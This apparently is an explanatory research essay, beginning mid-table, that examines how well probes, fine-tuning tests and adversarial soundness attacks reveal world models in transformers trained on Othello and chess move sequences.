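| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every model is more likely to merge two boards if they allow the same moves, and the researchers report that all the gaps are statistically significant. But this tendency can explain very little of the low overall scores. The transformer's overall D-IB of 0.624 is a weighted average of 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones, so the first kind can make up only about 1% of all pairs. Nearly all the merging therefore involves boards with different legal moves. A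 model that distinguished boards only by their legal moves would score 0 on the first kind of pair and 1 on the second, and none of the models is close to those scores.

Even the gap between the columns has another possible explanation. Boards that allow the same moves tend to be similar in other ways, like the pair above, which share all but one of their discs. A model that gave similar boards similar labels would produce the same gap without using legal moves.

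A simpler experiment in the paper has the same problem. A walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The three middle positions allow all three moves, while each end rules out one. The transformer's D-IB was 0.626 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.710 for the rest. But pairs of middle positions are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs, so closeness could explain this gap too. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart, or Othello boards that differ on equally many squares, would separate the two explanations.

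### Fine-tuning or a frozen hidden state

Vafa and colleagues have good reasons for not relying on ordinary probes. A probe may be able to recover several different descriptions of the game from the same hidden state, and high accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. Probe results also depend on how researchers label the board, and linear probes failed when the discs were labelled black and white. The inductive bias probe depends only on whether two boards are the same, so relabelling the discs doesn't affect it. Finally, people often adapt large models to new tasks, so it is useful to know how such models generalise.

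The drawback is that the scores depend on the fine-tuning as well as the model. The transformer starts with the same weights in every row of the next table, and only the number of labelled histories changes.

| Labelled histories | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 |

With ten examples, the copies tend to give everything the same label. With 500, they distinguish different boards much better, but they also treat different move histories that reach the same board less alike. The original hidden state is the same in both rows, so neither row can be its true score.

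Fine-tuning can also damage what researchers want to measure. The main experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* used a transformer that predicts planetary orbits very accurately. After being fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, the model gave answers that implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and compared the fine-tuned model with a linear probe on the frozen original model. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model's predictions. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of each planet's speed and distance from its star.

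Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so more varied data might have done less damage. They also found the opposite error on simulated supernovae, where the original model predicted poorly. A probe on the frozen model correctly found little information about the energy of the gas, with an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% by teaching the model the task. These are physics models, and nobody has shown how much either problem affects the Othello scores.

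Vafa and colleagues defend their method on the practical ground that models with better scores also learn new tasks better. They fine-tuned the ten Othello networks to judge which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. They compared the results with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, leaving out the signs.

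Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives almost the same sizes, but their signs reverse the conclusion, because higher ratios go with worse performance on all three tasks. The untrained RNN has the highest ratio, about 23 compared with about 4.5 for the next highest, because its D-IB is almost perfect, but it comes last or nearly last on every task. The scores therefore don't predict which networks will learn new facts about the board well, at least when combined in this way.

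Prior training on Othello made the transformer more accurate on three tasks that depend on the colours of discs, which the legal moves don't determine. Its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on which colour has more discs, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the two halves, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the edge. Training evidently gave the transformer something useful beyond the current legal moves, even though its R-IB and D-IB didn't improve.

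### Whether the result conflicts with accurate board probes

The low scores can be consistent with a linear probe classifying 99.6% of squares correctly in Othello-GPT, because a model can encode a feature and still rely on an easier one. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* describes the same puzzle in language models, where probes find rich grammatical features but the models seem to rely on crude shortcuts after fine-tuning. The paper proposes that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract and how strongly the fine-tuning data support it.

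*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) supports this with experiments on other networks. Models sometimes favoured an easy feature over a harder one that predicted the answer better. Training suppressed features a network didn't use, but probes could often still partly recover them.

In Othello-GPT, legal moves are plausibly the easier feature. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves at layer 5, where the board is also easy to read. The final classifier needs only the legal moves, so they should be especially easy to use near the output, where fine-tuning attaches the new task.

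Random labels also penalize a model that encodes the board square by square. Two boards that differ by one disc have similar hidden states in such a model, so a copy trained on only 100 examples will tend to give them the same label. This lowers D-IB even if both boards are stored perfectly. The general version of the inductive bias probe can allow for this by comparing the model with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state, but for Othello the researchers used a version that treats the labels of any two different boards as unrelated.

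The result is therefore compatible with accurate board probes. It shows that the fine-tuned networks didn't generalise by whole boards under these conditions, but it doesn't show that the original hidden states lacked the board. The evidence that the networks favour legal moves is weak, because similarity between boards could also explain it.

Garg recommends comparing every probe score with a floor, the score that simple inputs can reach, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. R-IB and D-IB would be easier to interpret with the same comparison, using a learner that sees only the occupied squares for the floor and one that sees the true board for the ceiling. Researchers could also freeze the transformer and train a separate linear classifier on each layer to predict the random labels. If the classifiers treated boards with the same legal moves alike at the last layer but not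 at the fifth, even after the boards were matched for similarity, the network would probably be discarding details of the board as it computes its prediction.

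## What a failed test shows about a learned world model

A model that fails a test of path independence might have no world model, meaning no usable representation of the position and of how moves change it. It might also have a world model with errors, or have a sound one and retain information about moves it no longer needs. The right conclusion depends on what differed between the two move histories and whether that difference led the model to break the rules.

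### Five kinds of result

Suppose a probe can recover from Othello-GPT's hidden state whether c3 or c4 was played first, but the model's predictions are the same after both orders and stay the same for the rest of the game. This supports the third conclusion, a sound model with surplus memory. The move-copying network is the extreme case, since it stores the whole list of moves and its last stage still has to apply the rules of Othello to turn that list into legal predictions. Such a trace is a defect only if someone needs the hidden state itself to be a compact record of the position.

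If the two orders lead to different probabilities but the same set of legal moves, the difference may reflect reasonable guesses about the players when the training games are human, but it is an error when they are random. In the b3 pair, a network that gives b4 14% after one order and 11% after the other, instead of 12.5% both times, has slightly wrong probabilities. It still separates legal moves from illegal ones, so its model of the rules may be intact.

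A difference in legality is more serious because, even in human games, nothing about the players can justify playing an illegal move after one order and a legal one after the other. The network has gone wrong somewhere between reading the moves and choosing its own, which rules out a perfectly sound world model but doesn't show that the network has none. A network fails the test whether it makes this mistake in one position in a thousand or in half of them, but only the higher rate gives much reason to doubt that it tracks the game.

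A network can also merge positions that it should keep apart, because it has lost information or isn't using it. The damage can be limited. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to choose moves from a written description of the current position. The description includes castling rights, en passant and the move counters, but no earlier positions. The model made a legal move in all 1,000 ordinary test positions. However, its world model lacks one part of the position, the history of repetitions. It can't tell whether a position has already occurred twice, so opponents easily draw against it by repetition.

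In the last pattern, path independence holds in common openings but fails in rare positions. This suggests that the network has learned rules that work in only part of the game, or has partly memorised the openings. The random-game Othello network's high compression score doesn't rule out this pattern, because that test covers little beyond the opening. The network may fail in a rare position because it handles that position badly whatever moves led to it, or because it handles it badly only after an unusual sequence of moves.

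### A test of soundness without a threshold

Balogh and Jelasity connect these questions to illegal moves in actual play. They call a model *sound* if it plays a legal move after every legal history from which the game can continue. In their main tests, the model plays its highest-ranked move. The definition also applies to games that no finite automaton can describe.

Soundness is a weaker requirement than recovering the automaton, because a model has to produce only one legal move each turn, not identify all of them. In the simplified Connect Four, a model that always plays in the leftmost column with room is sound, though it needs very little information about the other six. Balogh and Jelasity chose the weaker requirement partly because of two theoretical results. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can be sure of recovering a language exactly from example sentences alone, even for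 quite simple classes of language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, under reasonable assumptions, a learner can eventually produce only valid sentences.

No one can check every legal history, so the researchers look for counterexamples. The model plays Black after a ten-move opening from its training games, and an adversary plays White. The adversary must always move legally, and it wins if the model doesn't. They used five versions of White:

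- One looks a move ahead and picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- One picks the move that causes the largest error in the board read by a probe.
- One picks the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in the detours that Vafa and colleagues used.
- One moves at random.
- One picks the legal move that the model considers most likely, so the model in effect plays both sides, with White's illegal moves corrected.

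Their 24 chess models cover every combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the model on which moves are legal. A move consists of a starting square and a destination, so the model learns to give equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece, then to every square the chosen piece can reach. The other two objectives add a linear board probe to each of these and train it together with the model.

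The second objective's targets depend only on the position, even when the games come from human players. Inferring who is playing would not help a model predict these targets, so if its predictions differ between move histories that reach the same position, the difference is an error.

### What the strongest attack finds

None of the 24 models is sound, but a single illegal move in 1,000 games is enough to show that a model is unsound, so the success rates are more informative. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games that White won in this sense, for models trained on 10 million random games and 16 million human games.

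| How White chooses | Random games, next token | Random games, all legal moves | Human games, next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest illegal reply | 97 | 99 | 38 |
| Largest error in the probed board | 54 | 81 | 6 |
| Model's least likely move | 52 | 90 | 7 |
| At random | 67 | 87 | 11 |
| Model's most likely move | 17 | 90 | 29 |

The gap between 97% and 17% in the first column shows how reliable a model can look in games it steers itself. On ordinary test games, 99.86% of this model's moves were legal, but an opponent that looks only one move ahead beat it almost every time.

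But these rates combine different kinds of failure, because Balogh and Jelasity also count it as a failure if the model declares the game over when it isn't. Against the strongest attack, the random-game model made an ordinary illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly ended the game in 50.2%. When White followed the model's own preferences, the figures were 6.0% and 9.2%. The attack therefore makes ordinary illegal moves about seven times as common, but more than half of its successes are false endings.

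False endings explain why the model trained on human games, oddly, fails more often with its own preferred moves than with random ones. They account for 21 percentage points of its 29% failure rate with preferred moves, while ordinary illegal moves account for only 3. About 70% of the human games stop early, mostly because a player resigns or the players agree to a draw. A model that ends a lost game early is therefore predicting its training data correctly, even though it violates the soundness criterion. The random games never stop early, so their data can't explain any false endings by the model trained on them.

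Counting only ordinary illegal moves also narrows the gap between the model trained on random games and the one trained on human games. Against random moves, the random-game model failed six times as often overall, but it made ordinary illegal moves in 9.3% of games, compared with 4.9% for the human-game model. The random-game model's games also lasted about twice as long (107 moves after the opening, compared with 50), so the two models made ordinary illegal moves at about the same rate per move.

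Adding false endings brings the random-game model's total to only about 26%, leaving about 41 points unexplained. Most of these unexplained failures probably happen very late in the game. The gap is small where games are short and largest for the models whose games last longest, and the researchers found that many models suddenly become unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest training game. This especially affects the models trained on all legal moves, which fail in more games than the ordinary models but last longer before failing. Against the strongest attack, the random-game version averaged 81 moves, compared with 52 for its next-token counterpart.

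The collapse at move 150 is a clear case of path dependence. The same position could arise at move 100 or, after some wasted moves, at move 160, and the model would probably handle it well only at move 100. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of game length, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The models are based on GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each place in the input sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors for places it didn't reach. A model could track the board properly up to move 150 and then fail because part of its input has become meaningless.

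A second set of 24 models, built on the LLaMA design, supports this explanation. LLaMA marks places in the list by rotating vectors through an angle that grows steadily along it. Some of these models, especially those trained on all legal moves, could still make legal moves after move 150, though they also showed a bias towards the training length. The LLaMA models weren't more reliable overall, and the strongest attack beat the one trained on human games 66% of the time.

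### Whether the models use the board that a probe finds

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in choosing the next move. If they are right, accurate board probes would be poor evidence that a model uses a world model.

Part of the evidence comes from the attack on the probed board. The attack increased the probe's errors, but it worked less well than random moves against the model trained on human games. When it did produce an illegal move, that move was legal on the probed board in only 14% of cases for the model trained on 10 million random games and 19% for the human-game model. So in most failures, the model played a move that the probed board contained enough information to reject.

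Training the model and the probe together gave a similar result. For the human-game model, it raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% of squares to almost 100%, but the strongest attack's success rate fell only from about 38% to 35%. Evidently, a model's hidden state can contain a nearly perfect board while the model still makes illegal moves.

The researchers also offer weaker evidence. They computed the direction in which a small change to the last hidden state would most affect the probe's error, and the corresponding direction for the error in next-token prediction. The two were almost perpendicular, which they take as a sign that the two tasks use separate parts of the hidden state. But the next-token direction depends heavily on which legal move the player happened to choose, and the board doesn't determine that choice, so even a model that relied entirely on the board might show little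 alignment between the two directions.

These findings seem to conflict with the successful Othello edits, in which changing the represented board changed the predicted moves. The difference between Othello and chess can't explain the conflict, because similar edits work in chess. Karvonen took the piece a chess model was about to move, deleted it from the model's internal board without changing the list of moves, and let the model choose again. Across 5,000 positions, up to 92% of the new moves were legal on the edited board. The type of games used for training can't explain the conflict either, since Balogh and Jelasity took their human games from Karvonen's collection.

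The choice of layer better explains the failed test. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, which is followed only by the final classifier, and that classifier can do little to compute legal moves from a board. If the network has already used the board in earlier layers, a copy left in the last layer may have no further function. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, made their edits at every layer, so later layers could respond to them.

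Comparing small Othello models of different depths tests this explanation while keeping the game the same. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer model predicts legal moves about 95% of the time, and that a linear probe can read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of a deeper model. Yet editing that board doesn't change the one-layer model's moves in the intended way. In a four-layer model with a single attention head per layer, the edits work much as they do in the full Othello-GPT, so the board affects the moves only when there are further layers to use it.

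Differences in training may still explain some of the results. When a model and its last-layer probe are trained together, the model can make the probe accurate by storing a board that nothing else uses. That could explain the results for the 12 models with joint probes, but not for the other 12. Editing the board in the middle layers of these chess models would show whether the models use it there. The finding is good evidence against a causal role for the board at the last layer, but provides little evidence about earlier layers.

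### Replaying the same position

An illegal move after one history doesn't show path dependence. The model may make the same mistake in that position whatever moves led there.

The position-only model makes such mistakes. Its errors can't depend on move order, because two move orders of the same length that reach the same position give it identical input. Mészáros and colleagues found that it made four illegal moves on 1,000 puzzles with unusual combinations of pieces. All four were moves of a pinned piece, which can't move without exposing its own king to attack. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, almost 10% of its moves were illegal. So if a model that reads move lists fails more often in strange positions, the strangeness alone may explain it.

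The types of error don't settle the question either. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures into seven groups. Only two groups, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly imply a wrong board. Two other groups were always among the most common. One consists of attempts to move a piece that has no legal move, and the other includes jumping over pieces and castling wrongly. Errors in both of these groups can result from a wrong board, a missing rule or a wrong record of the game's history.

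The missing control is to replay the position through another move order:

1. Save each history after which the model made an illegal move, along with the resulting position.
2. Build matched histories of the same position, as in the tests of hidden states. A search program can look for routes that differ by more than two swapped moves.
3. Let the model move after each history, and record its choice and the total probability it gives to illegal moves.
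4. Repeat the procedure on positions chosen without regard to whether the model failed.

Two short chess games can form a suitable pair. In one, White plays e4, Nf3 and Bc4 and then castles, while Black replies e5, Nc6 and Bc5. The other is the same except that White plays Bc4 before Nf3. The clocks match, and because White has castled, no earlier position in which the games differ can recur. It is Black's turn in both, and Black can't castle yet because there is a knight on g8.

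Suppose a model castles with a knight between its king and rook. If it does so after both move orders, the error is in how it handles the position. It may have missed the knight, or it may not have learned that a piece in between prevents castling. In either case its world model is flawed, but the result gives no evidence of path dependence.

If the model castles illegally after the first order and moves legally after the second, the order caused the failure. A board probe at a middle layer can help show where the failure arises. Finding the knight on g8 after the second order but not the first would suggest that the model failed to track the piece while reading the moves. Finding the correct board after both orders would suggest that the fault arises later, when the model uses the board to choose a move. If the model makes a different illegal move after each order, the position is difficult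 for it and the path affects which mistake it makes. If it makes different legal moves, the path affects its choice, but this pair gives no evidence that the path affects its ability to play legally.

With many positions, researchers can estimate how much of the failure rate depends on the path. Let F be the overall probability of an illegal move, and let J be the probability that the model moves illegally after both of two independently chosen histories of the same position. The share of the variation in failures that comes from the path is

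(F − J) / (F − F²).

If failure depends only on the position, the model fails after both histories or neither, so J equals F and the share is 0. If the position makes no difference, J equals F² and the share is 1. For a model that fails 10% of the time (F = 0.10) and fails after both histories in 8% of pairs (J = 0.08), the path accounts for 0.02 / 0.09, or about 22%. If it fails after both in only 2% of pairs, the share rises to about 89%.

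This estimate has to come from the positions in the fourth step. The strongest attack looks for histories after which the model is most likely to fail, so the model will tend to fail less often when other routes lead to the same positions. A legal move on replay would still prove that the path matters in that game, but an estimate from the attacked games would exaggerate how much it matters in general.

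The control can also separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of unfamiliar move sequences. Balogh and Jelasity changed both at once when they replaced familiar openings with random ones. A researcher could instead reach a common opening position through an unusual order of moves. If the model still makes legal moves, its failures after random openings probably come from the positions. If it fails here too, it has learned the position only as the end of familiar sequences, which would be much stronger evidence against a general world model.

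All of this could be done with existing models, since Balogh and Jelasity (2026) have released all 48 networks and 24 of the board probes in *chess-models*. The models trained to predict all legal moves are the best place to start, because the players' skill and style can't justify different answers after different move orders. The histories should stay well below 150 moves, because the known failure at that length could hide the effect of move order.
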